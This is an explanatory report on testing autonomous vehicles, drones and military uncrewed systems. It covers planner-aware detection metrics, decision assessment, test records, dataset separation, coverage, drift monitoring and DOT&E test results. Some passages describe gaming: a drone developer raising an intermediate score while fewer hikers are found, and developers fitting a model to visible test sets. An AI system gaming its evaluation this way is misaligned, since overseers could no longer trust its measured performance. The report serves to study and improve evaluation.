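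summed over the next few seconds. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. A perfect detector therefore scores zero. So does one that invents a pedestrian in a place where the planner would ignore it. In the worst-scoring scene for a leading detector of the time, a false object directly ahead made the planner expect the car to stop.

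Philion and colleagues asked online workers which of two sets of errors was more dangerous in 75 scenes where PKL and an older metric disagreed. The workers agreed with PKL in 79 per cent of 730 responses. These responses are evidence of what people consider dangerous, and comments from some workers suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

*Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) describes a related method that requires more accurate detection of the objects to which the planner is most sensitive. The same leading detector scored lower under this method, so some of its errors involved objects that matter to the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) expresses the idea geometrically. If the planner chooses the action with the highest expected value, a perception error can be split into a part that changes how the actions compare and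 a part that doesn't. Only the first part can change the plan, although it occasionally makes the best action look even better, which leaves the plan the same.

These arguments are plausible, but they don't establish that planner-based metrics predict driving better than ordinary ones. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained eight detector designs and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, giving 16 detectors. They ran each detector in the same simulated car, with the same planner, on 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in heavy traffic. The driving score combined the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

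| Metric for the detector | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with number of collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Change in the path's end point | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The nuScenes Detection Score, which adds errors in position, size, heading and speed to a form of average precision, did best. Both planner-based metrics were clearly worse at predicting collisions than the two ordinary metrics. Schreier and colleagues measured distances between planned paths rather than testing PKL itself, so PKL might have done better. The ranking is also uncertain because they used only 16 detectors and one planner. A correlation of 0.85 from 16 points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.95. But the correlations were all fairly high, and scoring a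 detector on logged data took four minutes, while driving the routes took three days. Ordinary scores are therefore useful for discarding poor detectors before testing the whole car.

More recent results support a metric that accounts for danger in a simple way without running a planner. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) penalise a detector for placing an obstacle farther away than it is or for failing to cover the side that faces the car. In their earlier closed-loop simulation, where the car's actions affected what happened next, average precision had a correlation of 0.699 with the collision rate, and the nuScenes score had one of 0.806. Averaging the nuScenes score with their penalty raised the correlation to 0.925. They also trained a combined perception and planning model to cover the near side of obstacles more carefully, which cut its collision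 rate by nearly 30 per cent. This is better evidence that these errors cause collisions than the correlations are, because the researchers changed how the model learned to perceive obstacles and then measured the effect.

### Working back from a failed mission

A drone's search for a missing hiker can fail because its lens was dirty, or because it mistook the hiker for a rock, searched the wrong gully, or recognised the hiker but failed to send a report. The mission result is the same in each case, but the repair is different. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), written for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the Pentagon, describes this problem using two crashes in which Teslas on "autopilot" hit stationary fire engines, and one in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. While the investigations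 were still open, outsiders couldn't tell whether hardware had failed, the software had a defect, or the cars had worked as designed. The paper concludes that mission-level measures alone can't verify a system's decisions, because testers can never cover enough of the situations it might meet.

Two years later, another IDA report, *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), divided a machine's decisions into three kinds so that testers could examine each in a suitable way. Executive decisions set goals and limits, such as which gully to search next or how close to fly to a cliff. Perceptual decisions identify the situation, such as whether a warm shape is a person. Procedural decisions select the next action towards a goal, such as a turn or a climb. A machine may make only some of these decisions. For example, a simple landmine makes the perceptual decision that something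 has stepped on it, while a human may have made all the others.

Porter and colleagues consider procedural decisions the easiest to test, by checking whether the machine reaches its goals when given sound goals and an accurate picture of the world. Testing perceptual decisions requires a record of what was really there and a realistic mix of cases. In their example, a machine checks routes for mines. It is right on 99 of 100 mined routes and 95 of 100 clear ones, so its accuracy is 97 per cent. If one real route in ten has mines, 69 per cent of its alarms are correct. If one in a hundred has them, only 17 per cent are correct, and an operator who relied on the 97 per cent figure would make many needless detours.

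Executive decisions are the hardest to judge from results, because a good one can end badly. Suppose a hiker is in one of three gullies, with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and a drone's battery lasts long enough to search two of them. A drone that searches the first two makes the best choice, but even with perfect detection it finds the hiker only 80 per cent of the time. A drone that always searches the first and third succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Testers would need about 290 searches with each drone to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference from mission results alone, at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

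One alternative to judging a machine by outcomes is to examine why it made its choices. Porter and colleagues note that military instructors judge trainees' tactics by asking them to explain questionable decisions, since an outcome alone is weak evidence of how someone will do next time. Experts can judge a machine this way only if its developers can show what information drove the choice, which they often can't do for a large neural network.

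### Intermediate outcomes and their limits

Porter and colleagues' other alternative is to measure progress between the decision and the end of the mission. They compare this with American football, where a coach can judge a single play far more easily by the yards it gained than by whether the team won. Many decisions come between an early choice and the final result, and each adds variation that hides the effect of that choice. Fewer decisions come before an intermediate outcome, which testers can often measure on a continuous scale. Developers can also train a system on intermediate outcomes. Porter and colleagues credit part of the success of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, to a method of valuing mid-game positions.

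For the three gullies, a suitable intermediate outcome is the probability that the searched ground contained the hiker. It is 80 per cent for the better drone and 70 per cent for the other, and testers can calculate both after one flight instead of 290. This is a strong argument for intermediate outcomes, but it depends on the probability map being right and the drone detecting whoever is there.

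Based on the terrain figures given earlier, the detector finds a hiker only 56 per cent of the time when it has five frames over snow. If the first gully is full of snow, searching it is worth 28 points, not 50. Engineers who used the detector's 80 per cent score and assumed independent errors would credit the drone with nearly all 50. A developer could then raise the intermediate outcome by flying quickly over snow, even though the rescue service would find fewer people.

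When Schreier and colleagues weighted average precision so that nearby objects counted more, its correlation with the number of collisions rose to 0.955, the highest they report, but its correlation with the driving score fell. They explain that the weighting favours cars that drive defensively, which complete less of the route. A developer who selected detectors by this measure could end up with a car that rarely collides but often fails to reach its destination.

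Porter and colleagues acknowledge the danger and cite Goodhart's law. They recommend several overlapping measures for each part of a task, tests in varied places, and an overall judgement of the mission alongside the numbers. They would also tell developers what the mission is but not the exact scoring criteria. Testers can still fix the metrics in advance by writing the criteria down before the flights without publishing them. The criteria probably won't stay secret, though, because a developer who sees enough test results can work out much of the scoring.

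When a learned component is updated, an intermediate outcome that predicted mission success for the old version may not predict it for the new one. Retraining can improve detection on grass, where the drone already finds almost everyone, and make it worse in snow. The share of frames with a correct detection would then rise while the number of rescued hikers fell. Testers can check for this by recording both measures on every flight and comparing them again after each update.

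## The data that must be collected

Someone who did not attend the test flights should be able to calculate every score from the records and rescore the flights under a different rule. A list of successes is not enough. Here is one complete record from a test of the hiker search, in which a volunteer plays the missing hiker.

| Record | Entry for flight 17 |
|---|---|
| Task | Find one adult in an area of 2 square kilometres within 60 minutes |
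| Configuration | Aircraft 2, flight software 4.1, detector 3.2, map of 3 February |
| Conditions | Snow on 80% of the ground, dusk, wind 9 metres a second; volunteer seated, in a dark jacket |
| Exposure | Take-off 15:02:10, landing 15:51:40 |
| Ground truth | Volunteer's position from a satellite receiver that the drone cannot access, accurate to 2 metres |
| Drone's report | Received at 15:43:05, 38 metres from the volunteer |
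| Harms | No injury; drone never closer than 22 metres to the boundary |
| Human interventions | Operator paused the drone for 40 seconds at 15:20 to let a paraglider pass |
| Abort | None |
| What the drone perceived | 15:24: no detection in five frames that show the volunteer. 15:41: detections in three frames out of five |
| What the drone decided | Left for the next gully at 15:26, came back at 15:39 |
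| Missing data | No wind readings from 15:31 to 15:33 |
| Scores | Scorer A: 1. Scorer B: 0, because of the pause. Third person: 1, because the test plan penalises steering, not pausing |

Flight 17 counts simply as a success in 41 minutes under the original rule. The log also shows that the drone flew past the volunteer at 15:24, detected nothing, and succeeded only because it came back.

### What goes wrong without each record

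Ground truth, the record of what was really there, has to come from outside the drone. If scorers took the volunteer's position from the drone's own map, a fault that shifts every position by 200 metres would shift the "true" position too, and the error would appear to be zero. In real searches, ground truth is often not available until later. A drone that finds nobody may have missed the hiker or correctly searched an empty valley. The rescue service may not know which until someone finds the hiker days later, so scorers should record the result as "unknown" until then.

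Calculating a success rate requires the number of missions attempted, known as exposure. Nine rescues could come from ten missions or forty, and people remember rescues better than uneventful flights. The count should include aborted missions, because operators tend to abort when conditions are hard. Suppose the drone starts 40 searches, operators abort eight because of ice, and 29 of the other 32 succeed. The success rate is 91 per cent of completed searches but only 73 per cent of all searches started. The record should also include who ended each mission and why, since an abort for a passing helicopter is not the drone's failure.

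Testers should record the measured conditions rather than the planned ones. Without these measurements, nobody can reweight the results for a region with more snow. Keeping the raw images also helps, because a condition that nobody listed, such as the colour of a jacket, may turn out to matter.

If testers don't record human interventions, missions that succeeded because of the operator's skill will count as the drone's own successes. Testers also need to record the configuration for each flight, so that they can tell which flights tested which detector and decide whether to pool the results. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists rapid configuration changes among the reasons testers struggle to generalise from particular tests. A machine that kept learning in service would have a new configuration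 after every flight. Porter and colleagues advise the Pentagon against such machines for now. They propose saving unusual experiences, retraining the whole fleet in batches, and testing each batch.

### Recording from inside the machine

An observer on the hillside can log the wind and the take-off time, but not the missed detection at 15:24. Porter and colleagues therefore propose a "built-in infrastructure for recording data". It consists of instruments inside the machine that log what it sensed and did, and a secure channel that carries the logs to testers and developers. At a minimum, the instruments log the machine's inputs and outputs. It is better to log the processing in between as well, because engineers can then trace an error to the part that caused it.

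They argue against relying on observers taking notes by hand, because recording the conditions and the response at every test point would overwhelm the workforce. Human descriptions are also too coarse. An observer might write "dusk, snow" for two flights whose images differ in every pixel, and the drone's different behaviour on the two would then look random.

Intermediate steps are fairly easy to log if the system consists of modules that exchange readable messages, such as a detector that passes labelled boxes to a route planner. In a single large neural network, it is unclear what to record beyond the inputs and the final output. Porter and colleagues suggest that testers may need to log everything early on, then cut back to a core set of channels once they know which ones matter. The logs also need protection, because an adversary might read them to reverse-engineer the system or alter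 them to corrupt its training or evaluation.

### Four datasets, and one that developers never see

Mission records show what the whole system did. Its learned components also need data for training and testing, and the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 divides these data into four datasets.

| Dataset | Use | Contents | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers train the model on it | Real or synthetic data | Developers and testers |
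| Validation | Developers check how well the model is learning and adjust the settings that control training | Same population as the training data | Developers and testers |
| Test | Developers and testers measure the finished model's abilities and limits | May come from the same population | Developers and testers |
| Independent test | Testers judge operational performance | Operationally representative; nothing in common with the other three | Testers and a trusted agent who helps maintain the data |

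The independent set stays hidden because developers will end up fitting their model to any dataset they can test it on, even if they never train on it. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of the hiker detector, each of which would find 80 per cent of hikers in the long run, and tries them all on the same 200 images. If the versions make independent errors, the best will score about 85 per cent by luck. The team will naturally choose that version and report its score.

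As with secret scoring criteria, the protection gradually weakens if testers announce a score for every new version. According to the manual, the independent set should grow over time, which helps. The manual also bans shared instances, but two consecutive video frames count as different instances even though they are nearly the same picture. Testers should therefore separate the data by flight or by valley rather than by frame. They should take the same precaution with whole missions, and Porter and colleagues recommend that developers get no training data from the test locations.

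The manual also calls for the independent set to include erroneous inputs and examples unlike the training data, to check robustness. This is sensible, but a set with extra hard cases no longer matches the mix found in real operation, so testers should score the representative part and the hard cases separately.

These rules focus on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. They do not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI, so they would not cover a drone flown by a general-purpose model like those in MissionBench. The department, which took the name Department of War in late 2025, still included the manual in its official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, in mid-2026, with no recorded change.

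Each dataset should come with a data card, a short document that explains where the data came from, how they were collected and labelled, and what they are for. A model card does the same for a trained model. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy officer, points out that no binding standard governs the structure of data cards or the labels they describe. One service's test data may therefore be useless to another until somebody reformats them. For example, one mountain rescue team might label a boot sticking out from behind a rock as a person, while another labels it as empty ground. The same detector would then get a different recall score on each team's data.

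### Getting the data out of the developer

Much of this information belongs to companies that would rather keep it private. In 2020 Porter and colleagues reported that the programmes they had dealt with refused to tell testers how their systems made decisions or to let testers fit instruments, because they wanted to protect their algorithms. Porter and colleagues conceded that sharing is against developers' interests and that the Pentagon had previously failed to make developers share.

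Under the 2024 manual, programme managers must make sure that testers get the relevant datasets, trained models and data rights. Test organisations must also help shape contracts to secure access to training methods and trained parameters. Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) write in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* that independent assessors with this access can compare the training data with data sampled from the place of use, and can retrain the model themselves. Without it, they may have to work with proxies.

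Courtney describes a January 2026 Pentagon memorandum that orders programme managers to enforce modular designs, with interfaces documented well enough for another company to connect its own equipment. Those interfaces could let testers attach a recorder between a detector and a route planner, but would not give them the training data.

How much access testers need depends on the claim they want to support. They can score the hiker search with a satellite receiver and a stopwatch, without seeing the software, so measuring a success rate over tested conditions requires very little access. Porter and colleagues ask for more access because they want to predict behaviour in untested conditions. They argue that without a model of how the system decides, testers must either test everything or accept an unknown risk. A rescue service buying a drone should at least require access to the flight logs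 in the contract, because it has little leverage after paying.

### Do the test flights resemble real searches?

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation, and the same is true of mountains. Testers can list the main conditions, however, and check which combinations their data contain. Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible combinations, usually pairs, that appear at least once:

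coverage = (pairs of conditions in the data) / (all possible pairs of conditions).

Pairs matter because some failures need two conditions at once. A camera may cope with white trucks and with bright skies, but not with a white truck against a bright sky. That example comes from Kuhn, in *Assured Autonomy*, a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which also works through a small case with four yes-or-no variables and four tests. In terms of the hiker search, the variables could be snow, night, wind and dark clothing, and the flights could be:

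| Flight | Snow | Night | Wind | Dark clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Four variables make six pairs, and each pair can take four combinations of values, so there are 24 combinations. These flights cover 19 of them, or 79 per cent. Further flights could cover the missing five, which are snow at night, snow in wind, snow with light clothing, calm nights and windy days.

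Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) adapted the measure to compare two datasets. They count the pairs of values that appear in the new data but not in the old, and divide by the number of pairs in the new data. In their example, a model has to decide whether a satellite image of California contains an aeroplane. They used 21,151 images from Southern California and 10,849 from Northern California. The images have 12 features, each divided into three ranges, which allows up to 594 pairs of values.

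A model trained on the Southern images did worse on the Northern ones, but a model trained on the Northern images did just as well on the Southern ones, despite having half as many training images. The smaller dataset may have prepared its model better because it covered more of the pairs in the other dataset. Only 2 per cent of the Southern pairs were missing from the Northern data, while 12 per cent of the Northern pairs were missing from the Southern data.

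This result comes from one pair of datasets and was explained after the event. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) ran a more controlled experiment in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. They trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. Accuracy fell from 99 per cent on upright digits to 17 per cent at 90 degrees. At 45 degrees, the classifier was right on 49 per cent of images whose pairs of features had all appeared in training, and on 18 per cent of images with at least one new pair. Coverage therefore identified the harder images, but the classifier still got about half of the fully covered images wrong.

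The measure that worked in California also failed to track the overall decline in accuracy. As rotation increased from 15 to 90 degrees, accuracy fell sharply, but the share of pairs in the rotated data that were absent from the upright data stayed between 5 and 10 per cent. The reverse measure, the share of pairs in the upright data that were absent from the rotated data, rose steadily. Cody and colleagues present their results as a rebuttal of critics who had found no correlation between coverage and errors, but the rebuttal is only partial because those critics had measured coverage inside neural networks. In early trials, the correlation disappeared when Cody and colleagues left out the one feature that changed with rotation. A rescue team that left clothing off its list of features would have the same problem, because it could measure full coverage even if its detector missed people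 in dark jackets.

### How often each condition occurs

Coverage also ignores frequency, so one flight over snow covers "snow" as fully as a hundred would. *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study with several classical learning algorithms, found that a skewed mix of data could raise or lower performance, and that adding more data did not always correct the effect.

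Europe's aviation regulator asks for data that are both complete, meaning that they span the required conditions, and representative, meaning that those conditions occur in the right proportions. Data can be nearly complete without being representative. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated near-collisions that filled about 90 per cent of the bands of relative altitude between two aircraft. But in most of the data the aircraft were within 500 feet of the same altitude, while the target distribution spread across 2,800 feet either way. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions was 1.04, and the paper treats 0.5 or more as a failure. The same data were rated "good" on a second measure, Cramér's V, so the verdict depends partly on the statistic. The target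 was also an expert assumption, and the original experimenters had not been trying to match it.

A rescue service can take its target from records of past searches. Stefani and colleagues recommend real data where they exist, then simulation, then a physically reasonable assumption, then expert opinion, with the source written down each time. A simple measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance:

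½ Σ | share of test flights in condition k − share of real searches in condition k |.

The distance between two mixes is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If 10 per cent of test flights and 40 per cent of real searches take place over snow, the distance is 0.30.

The 40 per cent is an estimate, so *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) reports a range instead of a single distance. Suppose the service has records of 20 searches, eight of them over snow. Before seeing the records, its staff believed that snow accounts for between 10 and 50 per cent of searches, and they give that belief as much weight as ten recorded searches. The estimated share of snow is then between (1 + 8)/30 and (5 + 8)/30, and the distance is between 0.20 and 0.33. With 200 records in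 the same proportion, the range of distances narrows to between 0.29 and 0.30. This range covers uncertainty about the staff's initial belief but not chance variation in which searches were recorded.

This quickly gets harder as conditions are added. Five conditions with two levels each make 32 categories, so 46 test flights would average fewer than two per category.

### Disputed and missing results

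Scorers will sometimes disagree, as they did over flight 17. They should score separately, without knowing which software version flew, and the record should keep both scores even after a third person settles a disagreement. Suppose two scorers judge 20 flights, agree that 15 succeeded and three failed, and disagree on the other two. The third person's decisions could then put the success rate as low as 75 per cent or as high as 85 per cent, below or above the 80 per cent threshold.

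Agreement on 18 flights out of 20 sounds high, but two scorers who both hand out mostly successes will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If each scorer marked 16 of the 20 flights as successes, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and κ = (0.90 − 0.68)/0.32, or about 0.69. A low κ usually means that the scoring rule is ambiguous, and the remedy is to rewrite it before the next flights.

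Missing results are more dangerous than disputed ones, because the event that destroys a record is often a failure. A drone that hits a cliff, for example, may destroy its log. Suppose 30 flights produce 24 successes, two failures and four lost records. The success rate is 92 per cent if the four are dropped, 80 per cent if they count as failures and 93 per cent if they count as successes. Testers should report the whole range unless they can show why the records went missing. Sending the key entries to the ground during the flight would prevent much of this loss.

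### Watching for change and testing again

Once the drone is in service, its surroundings will drift away from those of the test. Smith and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises vehicles and has to cope with new models as manufacturers introduce them. Manual 5000.101 requires a plan for monitoring such changes, timely detection of drift in the data, and criteria that trigger a new test. It leaves the criteria to each programme. For the rescue drone they might look like this:

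| Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Any change to the detector | Run the independent test set, then fly new missions |
| Conditions | More than 10% of a month's flights include an untested pair of conditions | Fly test missions in those conditions |
| Detector | Sightings per hour outside the range seen in testing | Engineers review the images |
| Outcomes | Five failures in 20 searches | Return to the previous version or to human-led search, and investigate |
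| Harms | Any injury | Ground the fleet |

Conditions and sightings are quick to monitor because they need no ground truth. But they are indirect measures, since a snowy month may do no harm and a detector can get worse without any visible change in its inputs. The service cares about outcomes, but these arrive slowly. If the true success rate is 90 per cent, a trigger set at five or more failures in 20 searches will go off by chance about 4 per cent of the time. If the rate falls to 70 per cent, the trigger has a 76 per cent chance of going off in the next 20 searches. If the rate falls only to 80 per cent, the chance is 37 per cent, and a small rescue team might need a year to notice the drop.

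The manual also calls for the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Returning to an earlier version helps if a bad update caused the trouble. If the mountain has changed, the earlier detector was trained on no more data from the new conditions than the current one, so the team needs new data.

The need to retest conflicts with pressure to update quickly. The January 2026 memorandum calls for arrangements with suppliers that let the Pentagon deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, although Courtney reports that authorising software for a military network alone routinely takes three to six months. At ten flights a day, the 299 failure-free flights needed to support a 99 per cent claim would take all 30 days, leaving no time to investigate a failure.

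## Evidence from military operational tests

Armed forces test whole machines on realistic missions before they buy them in large numbers. In the US, a 1983 law set out the duties of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office approves the plans for major operational tests and reports the results to Congress. Its public reports cover several uncrewed aircraft and vessels. They show in detail how component results and mission results can differ, but offer little evidence about learned components.

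### One test from question to verdict

The RQ-21A Blackjack is a small uncrewed aircraft that takes off from a launcher and lands by flying into a hanging rope. Marines use it to watch the ground around their troops. Operators at a ground station control the aircraft and its cameras, so it is less autonomous than the hiker drone. DOT&E's *RQ-21A Blackjack Small Tactical Unmanned Aircraft System (STUAS)* (2015) describes the aircraft's entire operational test.

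The test was meant to help the Navy and Marine Corps decide whether to start full-rate production of the Blackjack. Testers examined whether a unit equipped with the aircraft could support a commander on the ground. A mission began when the aircraft arrived at the right place and time and made contact with the troops, and it ended when the crew recovered the aircraft safely. Most flights were part of a Marine exercise in the California desert, where the aircraft watched over convoys, scouted and relayed radio messages. Later flights took place at a base in North Carolina and from a ship.

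Marines and sailors from three units flew and maintained the Blackjack. Four of the manufacturer's technicians helped, as they would in service. DOT&E's *FY 2015 Annual Report* (2016) explains that operational tests need realistic enemy forces and typical users, not hand-picked or contractor crews. In the Blackjack test, the opposing force (the people playing the enemy) included a Marine team that attacked the operators' computers as a malicious insider might, and a second team that tried to break in through the ship's networks.

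Testers measured both the equipment and the missions. They tested the cameras at different distances and viewing angles to the target, over desert and sea, and recorded whether operators correctly classified what they saw.

| Measure | Requirement or guidance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error in target location, for 90% of locations | 100 metres | 43.8 metres |
| Endurance | 10 hours | Up to 12.3 hours |
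| Vehicle-sized objects classified correctly, infrared camera | 50% | 100% |
| Metre-long objects classified correctly, daylight camera | 50% | 41% in desert, 43% at sea |
| Flight hours between aborts | 50 | 15.2 |
| Share of requested hours with an aircraft on station | None given | 68% |
| Missions completed | None given | 19 of 45 (42%) |

A mission counted as complete only if the aircraft launched on time, carried out its tasks and stayed on station for the whole assigned period. Under a looser rule that counted any time on station, 35 of the 45 missions (78 per cent) were of some use. DOT&E published both figures and concluded that the Blackjack was "not operationally effective". It also found the aircraft not operationally suitable, meaning that users could not keep it reliable and available enough.

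The camera located targets well and the aircraft could stay up long enough, but the system often broke down. Troops asked for 122.7 hours of coverage and did not get 38.9 of them. They lost 20.1 hours to failures in flight, 10.7 to failures before launch, and 8.1 while crews troubleshot sensors in the air.

The missions also exposed a problem that a test of the camera alone could easily miss. On 28 of 32 missions, ground troops asked for the aircraft to orbit to one side of the target rather than directly above it. From there, the aircraft's body blocked the camera for 5 to 30 seconds at a time, and operators lost track of important targets.

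### What an average hides

Users need to know the conditions in which a system works and those in which it fails, but a single success rate can conceal them. DOT&E's 2015 report gives an extreme case, in which a 100 per cent rating in one set of conditions was averaged with a 0 per cent rating in another, and the system was called 50 per cent effective.

A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen conditions. For the hiker search, suppose testers choose two kinds of terrain, two of light and two of weather. This makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. They fly ten searches in each combination, randomizing the order as far as the weather allows, and count the successes.

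| Light and weather | Grass | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Day, calm | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Day, windy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Night, calm | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Night, windy | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The drone succeeds on 64 of 80 flights, which is exactly the 80 per cent threshold. By day, it succeeds on 19 flights out of 20 with or without wind. At night, wind cuts successes from 18 out of 20 to 8. If wind made no difference at night, a gap this wide would arise by chance in only about one test in 450. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another, as the effect of wind here depends on whether it is dark. Perhaps the camera needs longer exposures in the dark, and wind blurs the images.

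Averaged over day and night, wind lowers the success rate by 25 percentage points, which describes neither. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no results, can separate the effects. With *p* as the probability of success, and "night" and "wind" equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent, the pooled results for the two terrains give

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 2.94 − 0.75 × night − 2.60 × (night × wind).

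Wind has no term of its own because it did not reduce success by day. The last term applies only on windy nights, when it lowers the predicted success rate from 90 per cent to 40 per cent.

Testers who changed one condition at a time would have missed the drone's poor performance on windy nights. Starting from a calm day over grass, they would have tried wind, then darkness, then snow, but never wind and darkness together. The drone would have succeeded on at least nine out of ten flights in each test. With the factorial results, the rescue service can ground the drone on windy nights. In the other conditions, it succeeded on 56 of 60 flights (93 per cent).

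Real tests have shown similar patterns. DOT&E's 2015 report describes a system that helps helicopters aim missiles at small, fast boats. Logistic regression showed that an interaction between factors pushed its performance well below the requirement in one scenario, which suggested that its algorithm needed improvement. The Blackjack's infrared camera classified metre-long objects correctly 48 per cent of the time in the desert but 11 per cent at sea, probably because its autofocus worked poorly on the uniform surface of the water.

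At this level of detail, each combination gets few flights. Three successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the drone's testers know that it performs badly on windy nights over snow but not how badly. DOT&E's finding that the Blackjack's daylight camera missed its 50 per cent requirement is uncertain for the same reason, since the 80 per cent confidence interval in the desert ran from 24 to 60 per cent. The poor mission result is more certain. If the missions were independent, 19 successes out of 45 give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 28 to 58 per cent.

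Many tests are also too short to measure reliability. According to the 2015 report, 27 per cent of the programmes in one annual review had operational tests shorter than the failure-free time they were supposed to demonstrate. Testers can add evidence from outside the test. The Marines sent some Blackjacks overseas before the test had finished, and these flew 995 hours, compared with 234 in the test. DOT&E used the daily summaries from that deployment to show that engine modules lasted an average of 49 hours, rather than the 100 the manufacturer had stated. Daily summaries work well for counting engine replacements, but they are much weaker evidence of whether camera operators identified objects correctly.

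### A minesweeper that was rarely ready

The US Navy's Unmanned Influence Sweep System (UISS) is an uncrewed boat that tows a magnetic cable and a noise generator to imitate a ship and set off mines. The boat follows pre-planned tracks while a remote operator watches for obstacles. DOT&E's yearly summaries, titled *Unmanned Influence Sweep System (UISS)*, cover three rounds of testing.

In the first, off Florida in 2019, the boat could sweep mines but did not always clear as many as planned, because the planning figures were inaccurate. The noise generator failed during the test, and nobody noticed until afterwards. Testers could not compare the results with the Navy's requirements because an incorrect directive had led planners to prepare for mines with the wrong characteristics. Range safety rules also prevented night operations.

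In 2021 sailors ran full missions from a ship off California. The boat activated the simulated mines, but DOT&E noted that maintenance problems and a shortage of targets had limited the Navy to about half of the planned runs in shallow water. The following year, DOT&E reported that the boat had performed as designed against a limited set of simulated mines. DOT&E keeps the success rates secret. When operated from a ship, however, the system was available only 29 per cent of the time, and DOT&E judged it not operationally suitable. The Navy declared it ready for initial use in July 2022, based on its own assessment.

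The boat is part of a larger package of minehunting equipment. DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* records that in June 2025 the Secretary of the Navy certified ships with this package to replace older minesweepers in the Middle East. The Navy ran no operational tests of the package that fiscal year. DOT&E could not determine whether the package was effective, because it lacked data on two systems that helicopters carry.

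Nine months later, Iran reportedly began laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz. In Military Times' *The US has counter-mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026), retired officers disagreed about whether the new equipment would work. Anthony Cowden pointed out that the Navy can declare a system ready for initial use even if it sweeps only a tenth as well as the old one. Mike Sparks, a former minesweeper commander who had once been sceptical, expected the new equipment to succeed. Both had long experience, but no published test could settle their disagreement.

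### Updates and learned decisions

A test result applies only to the configuration tested, which is also a problem for systems with no known learned components. The Triton is a large uncrewed aircraft that the Navy uses for surveillance at sea. According to DOT&E's *MQ-4C Triton*, the Navy has put five more configurations into service since it declared the aircraft ready for initial use in July 2023, without operationally testing any of them. It is still unknown how well the Triton performs its main mission, intercepting signals.

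The Navy proposed to use flights by a prototype of the MQ-25, an uncrewed tanker aircraft, to support a production decision. DOT&E's *MQ-25® Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)* calls this evidence inadequate, partly because the prototype's fuel system, communications and ground station differed from those of the planned aircraft.

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous aircraft that will fly alongside crewed fighters, are closer to the systems that mission-outcome metrics now need to cover. MeriTalk describes a multi-day exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, in which an Air Force unit flew them with crewed aircraft through simulated scenarios. Operational testers observed the exercise under a new, faster process that lets them collect data from exercises that units run themselves. The process lets testers see realistic users early. But a unit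 exploring new tactics may not vary the conditions systematically, and an exercise without a fixed scoring rule can't produce a success rate. The published account doesn't report the number of missions or a success rate, or describe what any learned component decided.

No US operational test with published mission results appears to cover a learned component that makes mission decisions. Human operators controlled the Blackjack, and the minesweeper followed tracks that people had planned. Classified reports may contain such results. The public evidence shows that mission-outcome metrics can expose failures in uncrewed machines. It is still unclear whether a few dozen missions are enough to predict how a machine that has learned to choose its own actions will perform.

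### What the rules require of systems that learn

Under the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, testers evaluate an AI model together with the rest of the system and its users. They must run the trained model in its planned environment and consider whether compressing or converting it for different hardware has changed its behaviour. They then run operational test cases, examine the consequences of errors, and look for unexpected behaviour when the parts work together.

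Under the manual, testers should record more than success and failure. They should measure how often the system performs its tasks correctly, how often it does something unintended, how quickly it responds, and whether users can predict its actions and react in time when it behaves unexpectedly. In the hiker search, an operator might see the drone leave a gully early and have to decide whether it has finished searching or missed part of the ground. A test that recorded only rescues would not show how often operators made that judgment correctly.

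Each test plan must include conditions that could push the system outside its expected limits, such as deliberately corrupted data. It must also state when and how often developers train the model, and whether any training happens during the test.

The manual still excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and generative AI. The department says it will extend the manual when test procedures for these methods mature. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) promises an overhaul of test policy and manuals but does not say when the excluded methods will be covered.

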